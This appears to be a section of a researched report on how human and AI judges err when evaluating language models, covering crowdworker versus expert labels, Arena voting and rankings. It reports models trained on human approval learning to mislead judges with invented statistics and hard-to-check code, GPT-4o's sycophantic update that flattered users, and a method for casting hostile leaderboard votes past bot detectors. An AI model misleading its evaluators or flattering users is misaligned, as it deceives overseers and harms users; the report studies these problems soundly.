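Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 used models that have long since been replaced, but they are still informative because they compared the judges' verdicts with a separate check of the facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models were given hidden instructions to write some of these cautiously and others authoritatively, and a further set varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers from Prolific marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers marked 300 of them again to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

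| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' figures rank the three styles in the reverse of the researchers' order. A buyer who relied on them would pick the authoritative style as the most accurate, although the researchers found errors in it about twice as often as in the cautious one. The researchers' percentages come from only about 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three outputs, but chance can hardly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers' count is also an estimate, because they weren't specialists in the subjects and they knew what they were testing.

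The crowdworkers were paying attention. In a first experiment with 900 outputs, the team included answers that belonged to a different prompt, and the workers rated these below the proper answer more than 97% of the time. Attention checks like this catch people who don't read the answers, but not those who read a false answer and believe it.

The workers probably had too little time to do much else. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the task paid 60 pence per pair of outputs, and median earnings across the experiments were above £13 an hour. That suggests a typical pair took less than three minutes, including the search for six other kinds of error. Higher pay per item might therefore remove some of this shared error, without hiring anyone who knows more.

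Hosking and colleagues also asked separate crowdworkers to rate the outputs from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusals lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misreported source material lowered them much less, so a reward model trained on such ratings would learn only a weak penalty for being wrong. Longer answers got higher ratings until they became repetitive. More assertive answers also got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though the researchers couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers sounded more assertive.

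Voting may have made the undercount worse. Each output in the first experiment received four sets of error marks, and the researchers kept the most common verdict. If only one of the four workers looked up a date and found it wrong, the other three outvoted that worker. Treating a single objection as a reason to check would make more sense for finding mistakes.

### When a model trains on the judges' approval

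The error that a pool of judges shares can change as a model is trained, so a developer can't rely on measuring it once and subtracting it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model fooled judges more easily after it was trained to win human approval, even though nobody had asked it to deceive.

The main task was reading comprehension. A small model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. The researchers trained it using two reward models, one trained on votes from Arena and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about passages of this kind. In a second task, another small model wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found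 that human judges mostly ran a couple of simple tests.

Thirty-five people from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the arguments and had three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and compared the verdicts with the correct answers.

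| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often than before, but the outputs were barely more correct. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. If every judge were right 41.5% of the time on every question, a majority vote of nine judges would be right only about 30% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse.

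The judges worked at least as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes per argument both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote more tests for it. But training had changed the outputs. The trained reading model's arguments included made-up statistics that judges found convincing, and they consistently supported one answer, while the original model's arguments sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other. The trained programming model's code was hard to follow, so judges relied on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs passed.

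The problem seems to come from the source of the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem also occurred with the second reading reward, even though the evaluators who supplied its training data had worked without a time limit.

However, the models were small, and the judges in the final test had only minutes to decide. The study also didn't compare judges with different levels of knowledge, so it can't show whether a specialist would have resisted the same arguments. Still, it gives developers a reason to measure $b$ again after each round of training, since the figure for an earlier model may be too low for the current one.

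### What a vote on Arena records

Arena has far more votes than any experiment, so it is a good place to see which errors a large number of votes has removed. The site started as the research project Chatbot Arena, became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper, describes the procedure. A visitor types any question, and two models answer side by side, with their names hidden until the visitor votes. The visitor can vote for either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until one model seems better.

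In January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. By June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. These totals may not all count the same thing, since in February Arena cited "5+ million real-world votes" behind another of its products.

Chance was already a small source of error in 2024, when each model had about 8,000 votes on average and its win rate had a standard error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. Any larger error shared across votes affected accuracy more than chance did, and the votes collected since then haven't reduced it.

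Most of the site's checks look for bots and misdirected requests. They include:

- two commercial bot detectors, from Cloudflare and Google;
- a daily limit on votes from one internet address;
- a comparison of each user's voting pattern with past patterns;
- removal of the most frequently repeated prompts;
- removal of conversations that reveal a model's name;
- since September 2025, removal of requests for pictures sent to models that can't produce them, as LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records.

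A person who reads both answers about ibuprofen and warfarin and honestly prefers the wrong one passes every check on this list.

### Careless votes and hostile votes

In December 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal calculated how far bad votes could change the Arena ranking in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models and treated them as correct. They then replaced 10% of them either with random votes, to simulate visitors who click without reading, or with votes that always favored one model, to simulate a developer who cheats.

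| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes from careless visitors are independent errors, which pull all the scores closer together without favouring any model. The two five-place moves went in opposite directions and probably reflect how few votes the test had, as the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data. With far more votes, the same share of random votes would move the ranks less. Hostile votes, by contrast, all push the same way, so if they stay at 10% of the total, they do as much harm among 82 million votes as among 55,000.

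Casting these votes would take some skill, because the attacker has to recognise the target model without seeing its name. The researchers did this by checking whether the target model would have been likely to produce each word of an answer. Their program recognised between 91% and 100% of the target's answers, depending on the model. In October 2024 they also ran 100 automated queries on the live site and got past its bot detectors, casting only ties to avoid distorting the ranking. A hostile campaign would need many more votes today to reach 10% of the total. A new model is an easier target because it has fewer votes. Arena said in 2025 that it published the score of a model tested before release after as few as 2,000 votes.

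Careless voters are also hard to filter out, because the obvious method, dropping people who often disagree with everyone else, can drop careful people too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science undergraduates unlimited time to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, never rose above 0.27 on any aspect of the answers and was sometimes negative.

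### Adjusting for length and formatting

In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the software engineer Goedecke describes asking two models on the arena site about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India. Both gave long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he couldn't tell which was better. A voter in that position may judge by appearance instead, and he thinks this is why long, friendly answers with emojis did so well.

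In 2024 the site introduced an adjustment for this, called style control. It adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula that turns votes into scores. With answer length as the only measure, a simplified version is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A + \gamma d)}}$$

Here $d$ is how much longer answer B is than answer A, and $\gamma$ is how strongly length influences voters, which the site estimates together with the scores from the votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers, and $\gamma d$ is 0.4. The longer answers win 60% of the votes, which would give that model a higher score without the adjustment. The formula attributes the whole advantage to length, so the two models get the same score.

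The real adjustment covers length and formatting such as headings and lists. Goedecke reports that the site introduced it after GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, outranked Claude models that he considered clearly better. Anthropic's models then rose in the ranking, while OpenAI's and xAI's fell.

This adjustment subtracts a known shared error, and it works only for features that someone has thought to measure. An invented statistic can be short and plainly formatted, so it would keep most of its appeal after the adjustment. The adjustment can also penalise useful detail. If an answer about warfarin is longer because it includes a bleeding warning, some of the votes it gets for the warning may be credited to its length.

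### A separate ranking for expert prompts

In November 2025, LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* introduced Arena Expert, which ranks models using only the hardest prompts from expert users. It also introduced rankings by field, including law, medicine and mathematics. The results can differ a lot from the general ranking. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports scores from 1 December 2025, with style control applied. In general use, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 scored 1,545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,440. On a chess-style scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a five-point gap is almost an even match, while a 105-point gap means the stronger model wins about 65% of the time.

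The comparison can't show that expert voters notice what others miss, because the questions change along with the voters. A harder question may reveal a real difference between two models that are equally good at easy ones, whoever is voting. To separate the effect of the voters from that of the questions, the site would need experts and other visitors to vote on the same pairs of answers. The expert ranking also relies on the site's classification of prompts and users rather than on checked credentials.

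The distinction matters less to a developer of medical software, because the expert ranking is closer to the intended use in both respects. The general ranking could mislead someone choosing a model for specialist work, because Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 looked interchangeable in it.

### The Llama 4 variant and the dispute over open voting

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and entered a version of one model, Maverick, on the site. This version was tuned for conversation and tended to give very long answers full of emojis. It ranked second. When the site tested the Maverick that Meta had released to the public, it ranked 32nd, according to Goedecke.

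The site published more than 2,000 of the variant's match-ups for inspection. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the site said that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and that it would change its own rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in a podcast interview, also quoted by Willison, that the released version ranked lower because it did not have this tuning. He added that people should be careful with benchmarks of this kind.

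Real visitors preferred the tuned variant, so no bought votes or bots were needed, and more visitors would have confirmed its rank. That spring, critics separately objected that large developers could test many unreleased variants privately and then publish the best. Arena answered that the advantage was small, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and would vanish as new votes came in. That is right for a variant that won by luck, but not for one that won because voters like emojis, since new voters who like emojis will also prefer it.

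The harshest criticism came from the labelling vendor Surge AI, which reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one disputed vote, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a nine-inch round cake pan is the same size as a nine-by-thirteen-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has little more than half the area. In another, the voter preferred a wrong answer about when Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge argues that visitors skim for two seconds and reward length, bold text and emojis.

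The examples are good, but the 52% is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes, who judged them, or how it treated ties. Two people choosing at random between A and B would disagree half the time, and more often if they could also choose buttons for ties and bad answers. Read literally, the figure would make the votes close to worthless. That conflicts with the early data in *Chatbot Arena*, where GPT-4 Turbo won about 90% of its match-ups against the much weaker Mistral 7B, which random clicking can't produce. Chiang and colleagues also reported good agreement between votes and expert raters. Votes evidently separate strong models from weak ones, so the audit is more plausible as a criticism of votes on close pairs, where most of the competition between top models takes place.

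LMArena, since renamed Arena, made its general case for open voting in June 2025, arguing that unpaid visitors vote because they care about the answer and that nobody presses them to vote when they are unsure. It also claimed to attract specialists whom labelling firms can't hire and who judge answers to their own questions. It said about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers can't train a model on the test in advance.

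These arguments are strong when the question is what people like. A person who asked for a bedtime story is the right judge of whether it suits their child. For factual questions, letting people judge answers to their own prompts is a weakness, because people often ask about things they don't know. Someone who already knew how ibuprofen interacts with warfarin would have less reason to ask. Unpaid visitors have no financial reason to rush through tasks, but they also have no financial reason to spend ten minutes checking a claim.

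Both companies make money from their side of the argument. Surge sells the work of vetted, paid judges, so a developer who stops trusting free votes is a possible customer. Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and its annualised revenue passed $100 million within eight months, by Angelopoulos's account. According to its January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation*, its customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks. Arena also gives developers a share of the votes to improve their models. Given Wen and colleagues' results, this practice deserves as much attention as the ranking, because it can turn the voters' shared errors into training data.

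Arena has since accepted part of the criticism. In July 2026 it wrote that people are slow to check claims, so votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct. It added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. The site draws a random sample of match-ups, checks each claim in the answers with several verifiers, and gives the result a weight of 25%. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, Arena says it kept the weight low because the checks are pedantic and don't always match what people find useful, but it considers 25% enough to keep an inaccurate model from scoring high. The default ranking still depends on preference alone.

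Replacing the voters with AI judges would introduce other shared errors. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer's own users can mislead it in the same way, and OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

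OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

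Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. The new version also did well in a trial with a small share of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. But some of the staff who talk to each new model at length before its release felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI decided that the favourable user data outweighed these impressions and released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

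A larger trial would not have helped, because the users in it did like the new version and a million more would probably have liked it too. The shared error was the gap between what pleases people in the moment and what OpenAI wanted the model to do for them. The trial was also poorly suited to revealing this gap, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data used in training. A model trained to win approval will look good in any test that measures approval, as Wen and colleagues had shown the year before. A useful test needs at least some judges whose errors differ from those of the people who supplied the training data.

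The testers fit that description because they were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy. Their expertise was in model behaviour, so the episode is weak evidence about physicians or lawyers. Their warning was also vague. Some worried mainly about the model's tone and style, and nobody had formally listed sycophancy as something to test for.

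OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It is harder to judge from one failure whether testers should have a veto. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't estimate how many good updates a veto would delay.

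## What domain experts judge differently, and how far they agree

The calculations so far used the expert's answer as the target and assumed that physicians err 10% of the time. Studies in which experts and lay judges label the same items cast doubt on both assumptions. The two groups often give different labels, but experts also disagree with one another more often than a 10% error rate would produce. On questions of taste or comfort, a lay judge who differs from the experts may not be wrong.

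### Two pools on the same pairs

The most direct evidence on preference comparisons comes from MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed the dataset to measure how often the experts' label differs from the crowd's.

With two judges per pool there is often no majority, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts gave the same label (A, B or tie) and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs. In most of these cases one pool called a tie and the other named a winner, but on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs (about 265) the pools named opposite winners.

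Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, because judges who agree among themselves were probably looking at easier pairs. Across the whole dataset, opposite winners make up 2.5% of pairs if every split pool counts as a tie, but 29.8% if a split between A and B counts as a vote for A.

Even the 23.6% may overstate the effect of expertise, because two pairs of judges from the same pool would also disagree sometimes. Suppose that every judge gives the best label with probability two thirds and each of the other two labels with probability one sixth. Two judges then agree half the time, as MultiPref's experts did. When two pairs of such judges are each unanimous, the pairs still give different labels on about 20% of items. Where one answer really is better, they pick opposite winners on about 10%. Real items vary in difficulty, which would lower both figures, so part of the 23.6% is probably a true difference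 between experts and crowd. Measuring that part would require a second pair of judges from each pool, which MultiPref doesn't have.

Jha found a similar pattern in the other dataset, MT-Bench, an older set of human votes on chatbot answers. The benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same pairs of answers. On 246 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed on 30.5%, and they chose opposite winners on 8.5%. They disagreed about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers, although neither group was a lay crowd.

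### Why the ranking of six models stayed the same

Jha got the same order for the six models in MultiPref from the experts' labels as from the crowd's, and likewise for the six models in MT-Bench, but warns against reading much into this. Replacing the experts with the crowd moved the MultiPref models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Neighbouring models therefore swap places fairly often if their win rates are close and hardly ever if they are far apart.

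For a gap of $g$ points, the chance of a swap is $\Phi(-g/2.6)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. With $K$ evenly spaced models, the chance that at least one pair of neighbours swaps is roughly

$$1 - \left[1 - \Phi(-g/2.6)\right]^{K-1}$$

Jha kept the range of win rates fixed and increased the number of models.

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves |
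|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

Jha also resampled the real data, found that a model changed rank in 28% of the samples, and took the match as support for the rest of the table. The match is weaker support than it looks because the six real models weren't evenly spaced. With their actual gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, the formula gives about 60%. The exact probabilities are uncertain, but a public ranking with dozens of closely spaced models would almost certainly change somewhere if experts replaced the crowd.

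Suppose an expert label costs $20 and a lay label costs $1. If the experts are right and the crowd's shared error is about two points, the earlier crossover formula implies that experts give more accurate results for the same money only once the budget reaches about $12,000. Jha suggests that lay judges' errors may affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual labels, and mistakes that cancel across a whole ranking may not cancel within one topic. Jha didn't train a reward model to test this.

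Developers validate AI judges against human labels, so the result can depend on who supplied the labels. Jha tested three open-weight models as judges, each on up to 2,500 MultiPref pairs shown in both orders. On the pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, all three models agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts.

| AI judge | Match with experts | Match with crowd |
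|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

With the inconsistent verdicts included, the gaps shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two judges the gap could be due to chance. Swapping the order of the answers had a much larger effect, reversing between 24% and 45% of each judge's verdicts. Jha first attributed the lean towards the crowd to noise in the labels, then withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge leaned least. The models may have learned the crowd's preferences from crowd labels in their training data, but Jha had no record of that data to check.

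All of this evidence comes from one independent researcher's preprint and two datasets with six models each. Selective reporting seems less likely because Jha set the decision rules in advance and reports a first run that failed to show the effect in one of the judges. The main weakness is the small number of models.

### When a lay majority matches an expert

A crowd's majority can agree with an expert more often than its individual members do. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six German-speaking Prolific workers mark whether comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. Three or six workers judged each of the 1,200 comments. A domain expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority on 106, or 88.3%. Where the crowd was unanimous, the expert agreed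 with it on 96.3% of comments.

Individual workers agreed more with the expert (average kappa 0.65) than with each other (0.47). Independent mistakes produce this pattern, because either person's mistake can make two workers disagree, while a careful expert adds few mistakes to a comparison with a worker.

The kappas imply that a worker agreed with the expert on roughly 85% of comments and with another worker on 77%. These rates are consistent with each worker being right 87% of the time and the expert 97%. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three workers would be right about 95% of the time and would agree with the expert on 93% of comments. The majority actually agreed with the expert on 88.3%, with a standard error of about three points. The shortfall could be chance, or the workers may have shared some of their mistakes.

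This was a classification task, and its specific questions reduced much of the need for expertise. Workers first said whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. In a pilot with a single overall question, kappa was only 0.175. Preference comparisons usually don't define the judgment this clearly. Simpler questions also can't help a judge who doesn't know that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin.

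An older experiment similarly found that experts did better than novices at harder work but not at labelling. *Comparing Experts and Novices for AI Data Work* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2022) recruited 11 experienced volunteer listeners from 7 Cups, an online support service, and 15 workers from Mechanical Turk. Both groups talked to a chatbot that played a man after a break-up, then corrected how it had classified their messages. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.517 to 0.589 when the workers' labels were added and to 0.576 when the listeners' were. The workers had the easier job, since each person labelled their own messages and the workers' were shorter and simpler. The listeners did better at writing new lines for the chatbot, averaging 4.0 lines each that expressed emotion, compared with 2.1 for the workers.

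Experts can also write the criteria and leave the labelling to others. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Non-expert raters reached substantial agreement when they applied these criteria. The paper leaves testing with expert raters to future work, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would have given the same labels.

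### What an expert's label is worth

One of the largest records of expert disagreement comes from HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions. 186 physicians judged whether answers met criteria such as asking for missing context or referring an emergency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Most cases had two graders, and 77% of all verdicts were passes, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is therefore roughly 0.36.

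If two judges have the same error rate, make their mistakes independently and are equally likely to err in either direction, their kappa equals $v$, the value of one label relative to a perfect one. Under these conditions, one physician's verdict in HealthBench is worth about a third of a perfect one. This corresponds to an error rate of about 13%, close to the 10% in the earlier examples. The verdicts are worth less than those examples suggest mainly because most answers passed, so errors account for more of the variation in verdicts. If physicians share some mistakes, kappa overstates the value of their labels, because two physicians who misjudge a case in the same way still agree.

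Clinicians also disagree when they judge tissue and patients, so written AI answers aren't the only source of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall and 48% on borderline cases. In trials of psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28.

Raw agreement is useful to a buyer alongside kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because kappa can be low even when experts agree on most answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians graded answers from several models, including two small ones that were mostly wrong. Raw agreement on the small models' answers was high, but agreement corrected for chance was lower. If two physicians each mark 95% of answers wrong, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so even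 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. The same physicians agreed less about how difficult a question was than about whether an answer was correct.

### Slips, missing facts and schools of practice

Removing a few bad graders would have done little to reduce disagreement among the physicians in HealthBench. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and dropping the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Individual disagreements may still arise because one expert misread an answer or forgot a fact.

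Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 15.8% of the variation to the criteria and the remaining 81.8% to individual cases. The 81.8% includes answers that every physician would pass and answers that every physician would fail, so it doesn't measure disagreement. It also includes both slips and considered differences of opinion, which can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice.

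The odds of a split among physicians were about two and a half times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous as when it was clear. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Physicians may picture different patients when a prompt omits age or other medicines, but they can agree on an answer that says the evidence is uncertain. Adding the missing details could therefore raise agreement, although the effect explains only about 3% of the variation. It would also change the test, because real users leave details out and a good chatbot should ask for them.

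Experts who have the same information may still follow different schools of practice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. After training together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The researchers treat anything below 0.40 as poor reliability. Replies about suicidal thoughts produced more disagreement than replies about attention deficit disorder, even though mistakes there are more dangerous.

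Interviews showed that each psychiatrist had a consistent approach:

- Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall.
- Expert B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and marked down safe replies that were cold.
- Expert C asked whether a reply suited the person's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores.

The experts differed most over whether the replies were clear about the limits of an AI. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 because C wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C's scores averaged 2.1 and A's averaged 3.8, so combining them gives about 3, which reflects neither expert's standard.

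Some of this disagreement would disappear in a preference comparison. A psychiatrist who marks every reply one point lower than a colleague can still prefer the same reply in every pair. On the question of limits, Expert C would have called most pairs a tie. But the difference in priorities would remain. Given a safe but cold reply and a warmer one with a small risk, Experts A and B could well choose differently, and a majority vote would depend on how many psychiatrists of each kind the developer had hired. Jafari and colleagues chose three people with different backgrounds, so their study shows that such splits occur but not how common they are in the profession.

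The dispute over limits is also partly about values. A and C would presumably agree on whether a reply says that it comes from an AI, but they disagree about whether it has to, and no further fact about the reply would settle that. A developer could ask psychiatrists whether a reply says this and decide separately whether to require it.

Physicians can differ over which values a decision involves. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians read 50 clinical cases and marked whether each choice promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. Two physicians gave the same mark 59.0% of the time. Only 17% of disagreements, or about 7% of all comparisons, were between "promoted" and "violated", and the rest involved "neutral". Physicians who agree on which values are at stake may still rank them differently.

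### Where lay judges may be closer to the target

A conversation about a personal problem can plausibly be judged by what communication experts consider supportive or by what the person who asked for support found helpful. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared experts and crowdworkers on 200 such conversations. The experts agreed moderately well with one another, with a median kappa of 0.58 over 21 questions. The median kappa between the crowd and the experts was 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of the questions.

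Crowd workers differed from the experts in similar ways, so averaging several workers' ratings didn't close the gap. In one dataset, workers still fell short of the experts after an hour of training. In another, at least one worker saw a reply as validating or understanding in 48% of the conversations where experts had marked that same reply as dismissive.

On six of the questions, however, the crowd's ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had asked for support. The median kappa was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowd and the support-seekers may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if their underlying judgments differed. Even so, a developer who wants users to feel understood would be unwise to assume that the experts' higher agreement makes them better judges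 of it.

Fiction gives a clearer case of two groups with different tastes. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), human writers and AI models imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The AI models either worked from instructions and examples or were fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works. Twenty-eight readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI excerpt for quality. The shares in the first row are approximate, converted from the paper's odds ratios.

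| AI excerpts | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples | about 27% | about 57% |
| After fine-tuning on the author's works | 58% | 70% |

A developer using the first row to choose between human and AI writing would make opposite decisions depending on whether it asked experts or lay judges. The division looks even wider in the majority votes that *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports from a similar comparison. MFA-trained experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases and lay judges in 44.0%. Fine-tuning reduced this gap from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7.

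General readers also barely agreed among themselves: in the first comparison, their kappa for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. This may only mean that general readers like different things in fiction and MFA programmes teach people to like similar ones. If the question had a correct answer, as one about a drug warning can, these figures would make an expert's label worth about five lay labels.

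The MFA-trained readers may have had other reasons for their choices. Some had written excerpts for the study, and although they never judged their own, they were comparing AI with fellow writers. The MFA-trained readers were also less likely to choose an excerpt that a detection program flagged as AI-written, while general readers were not. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. Their preference therefore seems to come partly from a trained eye for weak prose, and perhaps partly from dislike of a style they associated with machines.

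Earlier studies of stories and poems produced conflicting results. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two in which ordinary readers rated AI writing above human writing (in one, the human writers were canonical authors such as Shakespeare) and two in which literary experts preferred professional writers. Its own analysis found a group of mostly lay readers who valued readable text and a varied vocabulary. An AI tool for casual readers should probably learn from such readers, but a tool for literary editors needs editors' judgements.

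### Three roles for an annotator

Whether experts are the right judges depends on what the developer wants the labels for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority because they represent the public, in which case the developer follows their decision even if the developer disagrees.

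| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Compare with the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between judges is useful |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Don't expect judges to agree |
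| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't expect judges to agree |

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's early work on following instructions, published in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Removing people who disagree makes sense for that purpose, but it would defeat a survey of public opinion, because those removed may hold the minority views the survey was meant to record. In the same year, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely for themselves, which Coyne classifies as an example of evidence.

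Coyne recommends treating labels about factual accuracy, such as whether a medication dose is correct, as evidence and recruiting people who know enough to judge. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on community standards, so a representative sample of people is better than a specialist. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone mainly to the developer, who has a right to decide how its product sounds. Deciding whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed political question requires authority, because reasonable people disagree and the decision affects the public.

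Coyne's position on tone leaves much of the choice to the developer. A company may choose a formal voice, but it can't decide for a patient that they understood a warning about warfarin. A physician can verify that the warning is correct, but can only guess whether someone without medical training will understand it. A lay judge has direct knowledge of that, so paying for expertise could make the data worse.

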